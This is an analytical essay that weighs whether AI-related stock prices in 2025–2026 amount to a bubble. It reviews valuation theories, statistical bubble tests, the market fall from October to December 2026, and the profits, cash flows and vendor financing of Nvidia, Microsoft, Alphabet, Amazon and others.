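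GMO studied more than 300 such episodes. Grantham writes that in large developed stock markets, prices had always fallen all the way back to the earlier trend, as they did in the United States after the peaks of 1929, 1972 and 2000. Using the trend from before the boom matters, because a trend line fitted to later, lower prices would make any peak look excessive.

The approach has had some success. In January 2000 GMO assumed that valuations and profit margins would return to normal, and predicted that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade. It actually lost 3.5% a year.

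It has done worse since. By Grantham's definition, American shares were in a bubble at their peak in December 2021. They fell by 25% in 2022 but never fell back to the trend. He attributes this to the release of ChatGPT late that year. He still expects the bubble to burst "sooner or later", but he gives no date, so his prediction, like Dalio's warnings, is hard to test.

The main weakness of this measure is that it can't distinguish a mania from a real change in what companies earn, because both push prices above trend. Grantham accepts that a few of the episodes were real changes, including oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market. People disagree about whether AI belongs with these exceptions, and the distance from trend can't settle the question.

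A fall back to trend wouldn't show that buyers had been irrational, either, because in Pástor's theory most buyers are disappointed even when prices are fair. Grantham found no exceptions in large developed markets, which is some evidence that the rare successes are too few or too small to make up for the failures. But his finding covers whole markets, and the largest successes are usually individual companies.

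### Lamont's four tests

Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble, which he calls the "Four Horsemen": overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, heavy issuance of new shares, and an inflow of new investors. In February 2026 he found all of them except heavy issuance. Companies were still buying back roughly $1 trillion of their own shares, and few new companies were going public.

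This test uses the judgement of people who know the companies well. Founders and managers should sell shares if they think the market price is too high and buy if they think it is too low.

By June Lamont was much more worried. "The season of chaos is at hand," he wrote. According to Lichtenberg, the behaviour of chip shares prompted this more than the coming share sales did. Lamont measures dispersion, which is how widely the monthly returns of individual shares differ. It reached 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May, compared with an average of 7.6% since 1995. Only December 1999 and February 2000 were higher.

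That spring was unusual for the stock market. In May, shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix rose by 87.8% and 78.6% respectively. Each company made up less than 1% of a world share index at the start of the month, but together they produced 17% of the index's gain.

However, dispersion is poor evidence of irrationality, because in Pástor and Veronesi's model, rational uncertainty about long-run profits also makes shares swing widely. Lamont himself acknowledged that the moves might reflect a real change in what AI would earn.

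Lamont's point about profit forecasts is more damaging to the rational account. He argued in June that the clearest sign of a bubble is a surge in the earnings forecasts that people use to justify high prices. If he is right, November's low forward multiples are not evidence against a bubble, because a mania would inflate the forecasts too. Analysts expected earnings to grow by 20.2%, more than they expected at the peak in 2000, when their forecasts proved far too high. In 2026, though, their forecasts had so far been too low.

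New listings, above all SpaceX's record sale, have weakened the case that insiders aren't selling, but they haven't overturned it. In late May, Goldman Sachs expected new listings to raise a record $225 billion in 2026. That is less than a quarter of the $1 trillion companies were spending on buybacks, so companies as a whole were probably still buying back more shares than they issued.

The test also counts only public listings, so it misses private share sales. According to Chancellor, AI start-ups raised more than $200 billion in 2025, mostly by selling shares privately to funds and other companies. The quiet market for listings in February therefore made issuance look lower than it was.

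In a typical initial public offering, most of the money goes to the company, and an AI company that needs data centres has good reason to raise money even if its shares are fairly priced. Heavy selling by founders and early investors would be much better evidence of overpricing than the listings themselves, but lock-up agreements usually delay such sales.

Lamont still stopped short of calling the market a bubble in June. He has also described the largest AI companies' spending as a "rational gamble", comparable to drilling for oil. An oil company may drill many dry wells and still have been right to drill. This resembles Pástor's view of share prices, but Lamont applies it to the companies' investments, and investors can pay too much for shares in a company that invests wisely.

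### Caballero's useful overvaluation

The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that a bubble can be irrational without being harmful. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), he models an economy in which investors are too optimistic for a while and so fund capital that makes everyone better off later.

The model has two possible long-run outcomes, one with little capital and one with a lot. AI investment adds to the economy's capacity and shifts income towards the owners of capital. They save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and their savings can permanently support a larger stock of capital. Once the economy reaches either outcome, prices there are consistent with rationality.

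If investors price everything correctly from the start, the economy stays on the low-capital path. Temporary optimism can move it to the high-capital path by raising share prices and making companies want to invest more. Interest rates then rise, which leads the owners of capital to postpone consumption and fund the investment.

If the optimism ends before capital passes a certain threshold, the economy falls back to where it began. If it ends later, share prices still drop, but the capital stays and workers earn higher wages than on the low-capital path.

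In Caballero's model, people who buy at the height of the optimism overpay even when the boom succeeds, because the correction lowers the value of their shares. The investment can therefore help the economy while hurting the investors who paid for it, so his argument does not defend high share prices. Dalio predicts a similar outcome, though he expects most people to benefit too little.

Dalio expects high interest rates to end the boom, while in Caballero's model they are a normal part of the transition and are lower again once the economy has reached the high-capital outcome. A rise in rates during the boom is consistent with both accounts, so it can't show which is right.

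Whether AI fits this model depends partly on how long the capital lasts. Railway companies could fail and leave behind track that trains used for generations. AI chips may become obsolete within three to six years, according to Landoni and Wang, while buildings and power connections last much longer. If optimism ended early and companies stopped replacing their chips, much of the capital could become obsolete before the economy had gained enough from it to stay on the higher path.

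## Whether AI shares have moved as the theory predicts

From late 2022 to the end of 2025, AI companies' share prices and profits rose together. In October 2026 the shares began to fall, although Nvidia's revenue was still growing very fast. The long rise is some evidence against the crash mechanism in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model. The fall fits Dalio's warning, but it also fits several explanations in which investors priced the shares sensibly.

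### Prices and profits up to 2025

In the 2009 model, good news about a new technology eventually lowers share prices, because it brings the whole economy closer to depending on the technology. Gutierrez and Ready looked for this pattern in AI shares. They tracked every company that the five largest AI-focused exchange-traded funds held in January 2026, using data from October 2022 to December 2025. They used shares on the New York and American exchanges to represent the old economy. They measured profitability as earnings divided by book value, once with analysts' forecasts for the coming year and once with actual quarterly earnings.

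AI companies' profitability rose much more than the old economy's, and their share prices rose with it. Gutierrez and Ready argue that prices should already have been falling if the 2009 mechanism were at work. They cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were actively incorporating AI, and conclude that adoption across the economy was likely but not yet certain, which is when the mechanism should start to lower prices.

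A steady rise is what the flexible-date version of the model predicts. In that version, the investor adopts once the estimated gain in productivity reaches a threshold that changes over time:

ψ̄(t) = −log(1 − κ)/A₂(τ) + ½(γ − 1)A₂(τ)σ̂ₜ² + χ(t)

The first two terms are the cost of switching and the compensation for risk, as in the fixed-date version. The new term, χ(t), is the value of waiting to learn more. The last two terms shrink as investors learn, so the threshold generally falls while good news pushes the estimate up towards it. With this threshold, good news brings the expected adoption date forward by roughly the same amount whether adoption is near or far away, so the required return never jumps. In a typical history that Gutierrez and Ready simulated, adoption came after 11.4 years instead of 8, and the share price rose throughout.

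A defender of the 2009 model could reply that using AI is different from adopting it. In the model, adoption is irreversible and uses up a tenth of the economy's capital, whereas a company that gives its staff a chatbot can cancel the subscription. If large-scale adoption was still unlikely in 2025, both versions of the model predict rising prices, so the comparison can't show which is right. Gutierrez and Ready themselves say that the probability of adoption is difficult, if not impossible, to calculate precisely.

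This is a fair reply, but if defenders can always place adoption further in the future, no rise in prices can contradict the theory. The beta of AI shares would be a better guide than the number of firms using AI, because under the theory beta should rise as adoption approaches.

The choice of companies also makes it more likely that the data will show prices and profits rising together. The companies that AI funds held in January 2026 had probably done well out of AI by then, so their past prices and profits will both tend to show increases. Gutierrez and Ready report similar results for other indexes and sets of shares, but this helps only if those were not also chosen with hindsight.

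Even if Gutierrez and Ready's criticism is right, it rules out only one rational explanation for a crash. They treat the earlier argument from convexity as a separate mechanism that their results don't affect.

### Does uncertainty about AI lower share prices?

Juan Reyes, an economist at King's College London, found that it does, which seems to contradict Pástor directly. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), he built a monthly index from newspaper articles. He began with 34,187 articles from January 1979 to April 2025 that the Factiva database had tagged as about AI, and kept news reports from 20 American, British and European outlets. An article counts if it contains at least one term about AI (such as "machine learning" or "Nvidia"), one about the economy ("growth", "wage") and one about uncertainty ("risk", "unpredictable"). The index jumped when OpenAI introduced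 GPT-4 in March 2023, when the US government issued an executive order on AI that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Reyes then used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each economic series from the recent past of all of them, to estimate the effects of an unexpected rise in AI uncertainty. But the same news often changes both what people expect from AI and how sure they are about it. DeepSeek's model, for example, could have lowered the profits investors expected from American AI companies and also made those profits harder to predict. Reyes therefore constructed an instrument, a separate series meant to capture only the change in uncertainty. After an unexpected rise in uncertainty, share prices fell sharply and stayed down. Wages and hours worked also fell, while employment and industrial production declined less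 and recovered sooner.

But Reyes and Pástor mean different things by uncertainty. In Pástor's theory, investors don't know how fast a company's profits will grow on average over the coming decades. Reyes measures how much newspapers write about AI and economic risk each month. In *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, a summary for ESCoE, the statistics research centre that published his paper, he describes uncertainty about the speed of the technology, the jobs it will affect, and how workers and firms will adapt. This kind of uncertainty can lead companies to postpone hiring and investment, and investors to require a higher return on all shares.

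Both kinds of uncertainty can affect a share at once. In the earlier example, a share's dividend will grow by either 4% or 8% a year forever. Suppose worry about AI raises the required return from 10% to 11%. The table compares the share's price, as a multiple of next year's dividend, with that of a share whose dividend is certain to grow at 6% a year.

| | Required return of 10% | Required return of 11% | Change |
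| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of either 4% or 8% | 33.3 | 23.8 | −29% |
| Growth of 6% for certain | 25.0 | 20.0 | −20% |

The short-run shock lowers both prices, but long-run uncertainty still makes the first share more expensive than the second. Reyes's result is therefore compatible with Pástor's claim that uncertainty about growth raises share prices.

To contradict the theory, Reyes would have to show that an AI company's shares fall relative to the market when investors become less sure of its long-run profits but expect the same profits on average. His estimates are for the American economy as a whole, so they don't test this. The three jumps he highlights also fall within two years, which suggests that he had few large shocks to study.

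The result still creates some difficulty for Pástor's account. If uncertainty about AI lowers share prices in general, part of that uncertainty is already systematic risk, and convexity supports high prices least when the uncertainty is systematic.

### Tests for explosive prices

Some statisticians look for bubbles in the price series alone, without estimating what the companies are worth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a test of this kind and applied it to 12 large technology and chip companies. The core of it is an equation for a share's price on day t:

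xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + recent price changes + random shock

If δ equals 1, the price is a random walk, and today's level doesn't help predict the size of tomorrow's change. If δ is greater than 1, a higher price leads to larger further rises, and statisticians call the price explosive.

Sarkar and Wells re-estimate the equation each day, using all the data up to that day, and multiply (δ − 1) by the number of observations, n. They date the start of a bubble to the day this figure goes above log(n)/10, if it stays there for two months. The bubble ends when the figure drops below log(n)/2 for a month. Their main improvement is to allow for volatility that changes over time, because older tests tend to mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. On data from 2022 to 2026, an older test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies, while theirs found them in six.

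Sarkar and Wells report a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, although elsewhere in the paper they give the dates as January to August 2024. They also found bubbles in TSMC (from September 2025), Alphabet and Micron (both from October 2025) that were still under way when their data ended. They found no lasting bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, or in the Nasdaq index at any time from 2020 to 2026. In the 1990s data, the test shows a Nasdaq bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

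These dates depend heavily on the rules. The threshold for the end of a bubble is five times as high as the one for its start, so a share with moderately explosive prices can satisfy both conditions at once. A random walk would also exceed the starting threshold about one time in ten, so a false alarm among 12 companies would not be surprising. When the authors calculated margins of error for δ over 2022–2026, only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

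A share can also pass this test without any mania. Sarkar and Wells apparently use dollar prices instead of their logarithms, so even constant percentage growth looks explosive, because the same percentage gain adds more dollars as the price rises. A share that rose by a smooth 20% a year for 1,000 trading days would have a δ of about 1.0007 and a score of 0.72, just above the starting threshold of 0.69. If the company's profits had also grown by 20% a year, the ratio of its share price to its profits would not have changed.

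Technology can make rational prices accelerate as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, model a technology that raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. In their model,

log price = log dividend + constant + (bₜ₊₁ + ρbₜ₊₂ + ρ²bₜ₊₃ + …)

where b is the extra growth in each future year and ρ, about 0.97, makes later years count slightly less. The sum in brackets rises quickly as the technology spreads, and the price rises with it, even though nobody is overpaying.

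Chen and colleagues simulated markets that contained such a technology and no bubble. The standard test, which central banks use to monitor markets, should have raised a false alarm in 5% of cases, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices with their long-run trend removed and in 100% when applied to the ratio of price to dividends. The simulated investors know the technology's whole future path, which real investors in AI do not, so the error rate for AI shares may well be lower. Still, the simulations show that explosive prices do not prove irrationality.

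They then tried to remove the effect of technology from actual share prices. They estimated how prices had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents before each boom, subtracted the part that these measures explained, and tested the rest for explosive growth. They still found it in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but found none in the index during the AI rally of 2020–2025.

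The dot-com result is the stronger of the two. A bubble can itself cause companies to invest more and file more patents, so adjusting for technology may also remove part of the bubble. Explosive dot-com prices remained even after the adjustment, which makes them hard to dismiss. No explosive AI prices remained, but the adjustment may have hidden them, a serious possibility given AI companies' huge spending on data centres. The dot-com result also counts somewhat against Pástor and Veronesi's defence of Nasdaq prices in March 2000, although the adjustment doesn't allow for the extra value that uncertainty adds.

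An earlier study, Basele, Phillips and Shi's *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025), found much more evidence of a bubble and reported one in the Nasdaq itself.

| Study | Index during the AI boom | Individual companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basele and colleagues | Bubble, December 2022 to January 2025 | Six of seven large technology companies, all except Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | No bubble, 2020–2026 | Six of 12, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Micron |
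| Chen and colleagues | Nothing explosive after adjusting for technology, 2020–2025 | Signs remain for Tesla and Apple |

Apple is the only one of the seven for which the first study finds no bubble, yet it is one of only two for which the last study finds any sign of one. Because the results depend so much on the method, a single positive result is weak evidence of a bubble.

The tests also give little evidence of whether a price is too high. Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the tests can identify explosive prices but cannot prove irrationality, and recommend combining them with estimates of value, sentiment and returns on investment. The tests can also miss overpricing, since a share can stay overpriced for years while its price barely moves. Even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, the Nasdaq was above its level in April 1995, when the bubble supposedly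 started, so anyone who had sold on the first signal would have missed gains that the crash did not erase.

### A correction with or without a bubble

Andersson and colleagues, economists at the European Central Bank, argued in August 2026 that share prices were likely to fall whether or not investors were rational. On the rational view, Nvidia's shares had risen 20-fold since 2022 because its potential gains were enormous and hard to put a limit on. Following the 2009 model, the economists write that in past technological revolutions the higher return investors require has tended to outweigh the good news about profits. On the behavioural view, overconfident investors have pushed prices too high, and the fall may be even sharper when their confidence fades.

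They add that nobody can know the timing, that profits could grow fast enough to prevent the fall, and that prices might end up much higher than in August even after a correction. These qualifications make the forecast nearly as hard to test as Dalio's.

The rational half of the argument is also a stronger claim than the model behind it supports. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, prices fell only in the histories that ended in adoption, and investors never expected the fall. If AI were succeeding so clearly that central bank economists could tell we are living in one of those histories, investors could tell too, and they should already have lowered the price.

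The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Andersson and colleagues mention railways, electricity and radio, and the internet, but people remember these booms partly because they ended in crashes. A fair count would also include important technologies whose shares did not crash.

Their article is more useful on what happens after a fall begins. Euro area households have about €440 billion invested in American technology shares, mostly through funds. If prices drop and savers withdraw their money, the funds have to sell, which lowers prices further. A fall that starts with investors rationally changing their minds about AI could therefore end in the kind of forced selling that Dalio describes.

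### The fall from October to December 2026

The S&P 500 and Nvidia both reached record highs on 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke in Singapore. In mid-October, AI shares dropped as investors began to doubt that spending on chips and data centres would pay off. According to Novinky's *Akcie spojené s AI se propadly* ("AI-linked shares have plunged"), analysts saw the drop as investors sobering up after very rapid growth and did not think a bubble had burst.

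In early November, Nvidia's shares had their worst five days since 2022. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, blames the fall on a board investigation into the chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China, and high inflation figures.

Anthropic then went public on 19 November in the largest share sale ever. It sold its shares at $83, and they briefly traded at $115.10 before closing at $88.91 on 20 November. That day Nvidia lost 14% and the Nasdaq index 5.3%, Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The Nasdaq fell 17.9% from 6 October to 20 November.

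| Date | S&P 500 | Distance from the 6 October record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | |
| 20 November | | −11.6% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | −6.7% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −6.7% |

The week to 27 November was the American market's best in more than a year, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

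AI shares fell again on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. At the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8% that day. The chipmakers AMD and Broadcom fell about 8% and Micron 4.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

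Many AI shares had by then fallen far more than the index. In *Investice do AI* ("Investing in AI"), Hájková quotes figures from Timur Barotov, an analyst at the brokerage BHS. By his figures, shortly after 20 November Oracle was 55% below its peak, Samsung 49%, Micron 43%, Nvidia 39% and TSMC 28%. Bomey reports a larger fall for Nvidia, 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. The rebound that began the following Monday may explain part of the difference.

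The bubble dates from Sarkar and Wells would have been little help in choosing which shares to sell. Sarkar and Wells had marked Micron and TSMC as being in a bubble and Nvidia's bubble as over since 2024, yet Nvidia lost more than TSMC and nearly as much as Micron. Micron had also risen so much in May 2026 that even after falling 43% from its peak, it was above its price at the end of April.

### Several explanations for the same fall

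One day after the market's peak, Dalio said the bubble was close to bursting, so he deserves some credit for the timing. But he had been giving similar warnings for a year, and an index 6.7% below its record has not crashed. The case for a burst rests on the individual AI companies, whose shares fell much further.

Barotov thinks the bubble is now deflating and that this may take years. He says that if there had been no bubble and the profit forecasts were realistic, one could expect the shares to recover and set new records. Whether the shares recover isn't a good test of Pástor's view, because in his theory a fairly priced share that falls because growth turns out to be slow has no reason to regain its old price.

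The size of the fall doesn't settle the question either. In the dividend calculation for the S&P 500 in early November, investors required a return about 2.8 percentage points above the growth they expected. If that gap widens to 3.0 points, the price falls by 6.7%, which is the full drop from the October record to the close on 4 December. A slightly higher interest rate or slightly lower expectations of long-run profits would widen the gap that much, and nobody can measure long-run expectations to within 0.2 points.

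Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% in 45 days, a fall of nearly four standard deviations even for a share with a volatility of 50% a year. Learning about long-run profits is slow in Pástor and Veronesi's models, so ordinary quarterly results would rarely cause such a large move. But Nvidia also faced the investigation into Huang, the reports about China and, according to Bomey, an investigation of its accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission. These events could have hurt Nvidia's shares badly even if every other AI company had been priced correctly, so Nvidia's fall is poor evidence of whether there was an AI bubble.

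Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026), and it raised its outlook for 2027, but its shares kept falling. This seems to match the pattern that Gutierrez and Ready could not find before 2026. However, the 2009 mechanism requires good news, and on 4 December AI shares fell on bad news about OpenAI's revenue. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one trading day in Tokyo, as Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports. The fall on bad news fits Pástor and Veronesi's earlier Nasdaq paper better.

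The same day's trading fits Dalio's explanation poorly. The yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%, which should have helped shares with distant profits, and more S&P 500 companies rose than fell. Rising rates and a general rush for cash would have produced the opposite. One day is little evidence, especially as a weak jobs report that morning moved both bonds and shares, but it shows that AI shares could fall heavily without the trigger Dalio emphasises most.

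November fits Dalio's account better. Investors were worried about heavy borrowing by AI companies, and traders almost fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, told Reuters that "so much fast money has delevered out of tech", meaning that short-term investors had sold technology shares and reduced their borrowing. Dalio predicted this kind of selling, but Slimmon gave no figures, and investors who borrow also sell when they change their minds about profits. Reuters attributes November's losses partly to fears of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' election victory. Those fears are a reason to expect lower profits, whether or not investors need cash.

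Records of who sold, and why, would help distinguish these explanations better than prices can. Even if the records showed that investors had only changed their minds about profits, it would still be unclear whether the October price was reasonable given what investors knew then, even though it later proved wrong, or was a mistake from the start.

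## Whether today's AI leaders are sounder than the dot-com firms

Whether investors paid too much in October depends largely on how long AI companies' profits will last. In his e15 column, Stroukal contrasts today's market with the dot-com bubble because today's leading companies are profitable and have huge cash flows. He is right about the profits, but the companies that led the market in 2000 were also profitable, and their shares still fell steeply. Today's cash flows are less reassuring than they were a year ago because Amazon and Alphabet have begun to spend more than their businesses bring in.

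### Profits in the latest quarter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together earned about $149 billion in their latest quarter. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are "hyperscalers", companies that run enormous data centres and rent out the computing power.

| $ billions | Quarter ended | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | 77.5 | 65.3 |
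| Microsoft | 30 September 2026 | 92.3 | 45.9 | 36.6 |
| Alphabet | 30 September 2026 | 127.6 | 40.6 | 26.5 |
| Amazon | 30 September 2026 | 201.9 | 28.1 | 20.7 |

Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net profit. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports a 21% rise in operating profit, and Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%.

Net profit is a less reliable measure than operating profit, because it includes gains and losses on stakes in other companies. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% while its net profit fell 24%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), mainly because it lost $8.7 billion on shares it owned, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. Amazon's net profit of $21.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic, according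 to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Such gains depend on how highly investors value AI start-ups, so they would disappear in a bust.

Even operating profit doesn't show what a company earns from AI. Google's cloud business made $11.1 billion in the quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, which is good evidence that customers are paying for AI computing. But the division that includes Search and YouTube made $39.2 billion. Alphabet could survive a very bad investment in data centres, but its shareholders would still lose money on it.

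### The profitable companies of 2000

Most Internet companies of the dot-com era lost money. In March 2000, the magazine Barron's published a survey of 207 of them by the firm Pegasus Research. Nearly three-quarters were spending more cash than they took in, and 51 were likely to run out within a year. Only about one in seven of the technology companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 were profitable, according to Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who keeps records of American share offerings.

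These companies were mostly small, though. The largest technology companies made large profits, but investors who bought their shares at the peak still lost most of their money.

| | Revenue, financial year 2000 | Net profit, financial year 2000 | Fall in share price from its peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $23.0 billion | $9.4 billion | About 65%, by December 2000 |
| Intel | $33.7 billion | $10.5 billion | About 80%, by October 2002 |
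| Cisco | $18.9 billion | $2.7 billion | Almost 90%, by October 2002 |

Microsoft's revenue kept growing, so its shares fell mainly because investors would no longer pay as much for each dollar of profit. Cisco, which makes equipment for directing Internet traffic, had the same problem after its shares peaked at about 200 times its yearly profit. Worse, its customers sharply cut their orders. In its 2001 financial year, Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory and lost $1 billion. Its shares didn't return to their March 2000 record until December 2025.

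Today's leaders are much less exposed to the first problem. Nvidia traded at only about 18 times forecast profits in mid-October, so a fall like Cisco's would require Nvidia's profits to collapse.

Nvidia is more exposed to the second. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The direct cost of what Nvidia sold that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. Nvidia would fulfill them sooner if its sales kept growing, and it expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter. If orders fell, it would face Cisco's problem on a far larger scale.

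### Cash before and after investment

The case for today's companies is strongest on operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for buildings and equipment. Free cash flow is what remains after paying for them.

| $ billions | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure paid in cash | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
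| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Alphabet, 12 months to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 |
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Microsoft's cash figures come from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Its total capital expenditure was higher, at $45.2 billion, because the total includes some long leases that are treated as purchases. Nvidia needs far less equipment of its own because other companies do its manufacturing. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter.

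Alphabet, by contrast, sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in three months and bought back none, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Part of the $9.1 billion shortfall in free cash flow may be temporary. Inventories, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier, and operating cash flow still grew by 13% over nine months. But capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, and Alphabet plans to spend even more in the fourth quarter.

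Negative free cash flow means something different at Amazon than it did at a failing dot-com company. Many dot-com companies couldn't pay their running costs from sales, whereas Amazon does so easily and would have well over $100 billion a year to spare if it stopped building. This difference is the best argument for Stroukal's comparison.

The AI leaders could not stop spending quickly, however, because they would still have to pay for many of their existing commitments. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). As of July, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun (The Star, *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex*, 2026).

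Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company can afford its plans and expects spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* ("Cash flow 'burnt through'! Amazon's earnings call"). He predicts that annual revenue at its cloud business, now running at $184 billion, will pass $1 trillion in five to ten years. That requires growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. The business grew by 39% over the past year, so the slower path looks achievable, but few companies of this size have kept up 40% for long. Investors were less confident, and Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading.

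### More than $400 billion

Stroukal's estimate that AI investment will exceed $400 billion in 2026 is correct as a minimum but far too low. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, of which it spent $132 billion in the first nine months. Together, the two companies would spend at least $415 billion.

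In July, Microsoft forecast that it would spend $190 billion in calendar 2026. An October 2026 report by the Chinese news service 财联社, *微软，业绩全面超预期* ("Microsoft's results beat expectations across the board"), gives $175 billion, though this may be for the financial year that began in July. On either figure, the three companies will spend about $600 billion. The Star puts the total for large technology companies above $700 billion, which is consistent with the $732.5 billion that Landoni and Wang give for these three and Meta.

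Not all of this is AI investment, since Amazon's plan includes robots and satellites. But $400 billion is roughly what the same four companies spent in 2025, so Stroukal may have used an old forecast. The error matters for his argument about cash because Amazon and Alphabet together plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026, more than the roughly $348 billion of operating cash they generated over the past year.

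### Companies without an old business to pay for AI

The comparison with the dot-com firms looks different for companies that depend on AI for most of their revenue. OpenAI's revenue has stalled at about $50 billion a year, which is still far more than any Internet start-up had in 2000. But in 2025 OpenAI planned to lose money every year through 2028 before becoming very profitable around 2030, according to a Fortune headline reproduced in Nolan's *AI isn’t a bubble* (2025).

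Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. The stake reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and increased it by $0.2 billion a year later. The increase doesn't show that OpenAI has become profitable, because an owner can also record a gain when the company sells new shares at a higher price.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, went public in March 2025. In the third quarter of that year it lost $110 million on revenue of about $1.4 billion, but had $56 billion of contracts still to fulfil. It is more like the companies that laid optical fibre in the 1990s than like Microsoft, because it builds first and depends on a few large customers to keep paying.

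Oracle is in between. Its business software made it profitable decades before the AI boom, but its data centres cost more than that business can pay for. In the financial year to May 2025, Oracle earned $12.4 billion but was already spending slightly more cash than it generated. By November 2025 it was raising $38 billion of debt for new data centres. Its shares also fell further from their peak in the autumn of 2026 than those of any chipmaker on Barotov's list.

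These companies also affect how safe the hyperscalers' revenue is. Microsoft's business customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of services that it has yet to deliver. In January 2026, when the figure was $625 billion, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. Amazon's cloud business has a similar backlog of $578 billion. The hyperscalers will collect this money only if their customers can pay, and OpenAI can pay its full share only if it grows very fast or keeps finding new investors.

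### Suppliers that finance their customers

The profits of AI companies depend on one another. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the latest quarter. Nvidia's profit therefore shows how much other companies are willing to spend on AI, but it is weak evidence of whether that spending will pay off.

Other buyers, including smaller cloud companies, spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. They accounted for more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales. Some of them rely on Nvidia for financing. Estrada (2026) reports in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* that Nvidia has backed loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips. In 2025 Nvidia also backed a $20 billion funding round at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

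Suppose a start-up borrows $100 and spends it all on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia promises to repay the lender if the start-up can't. At current margins, Nvidia records about $75 of gross profit on the sale. If Nvidia values its promise at $5, but the start-up has a one-in-five chance of failing and repaying nothing, the promise costs Nvidia $20 on average, so Nvidia has overstated its profit by $15.

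In spring 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly questioned inside the company how it chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. On 17 November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". This is reassuring about future losses, but buyers who lose Nvidia's support may order fewer chips.

Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, is a bad precedent for the practice. It had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by late 2000, and many of them went bankrupt. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes underlying demand for its chips harder to assess.

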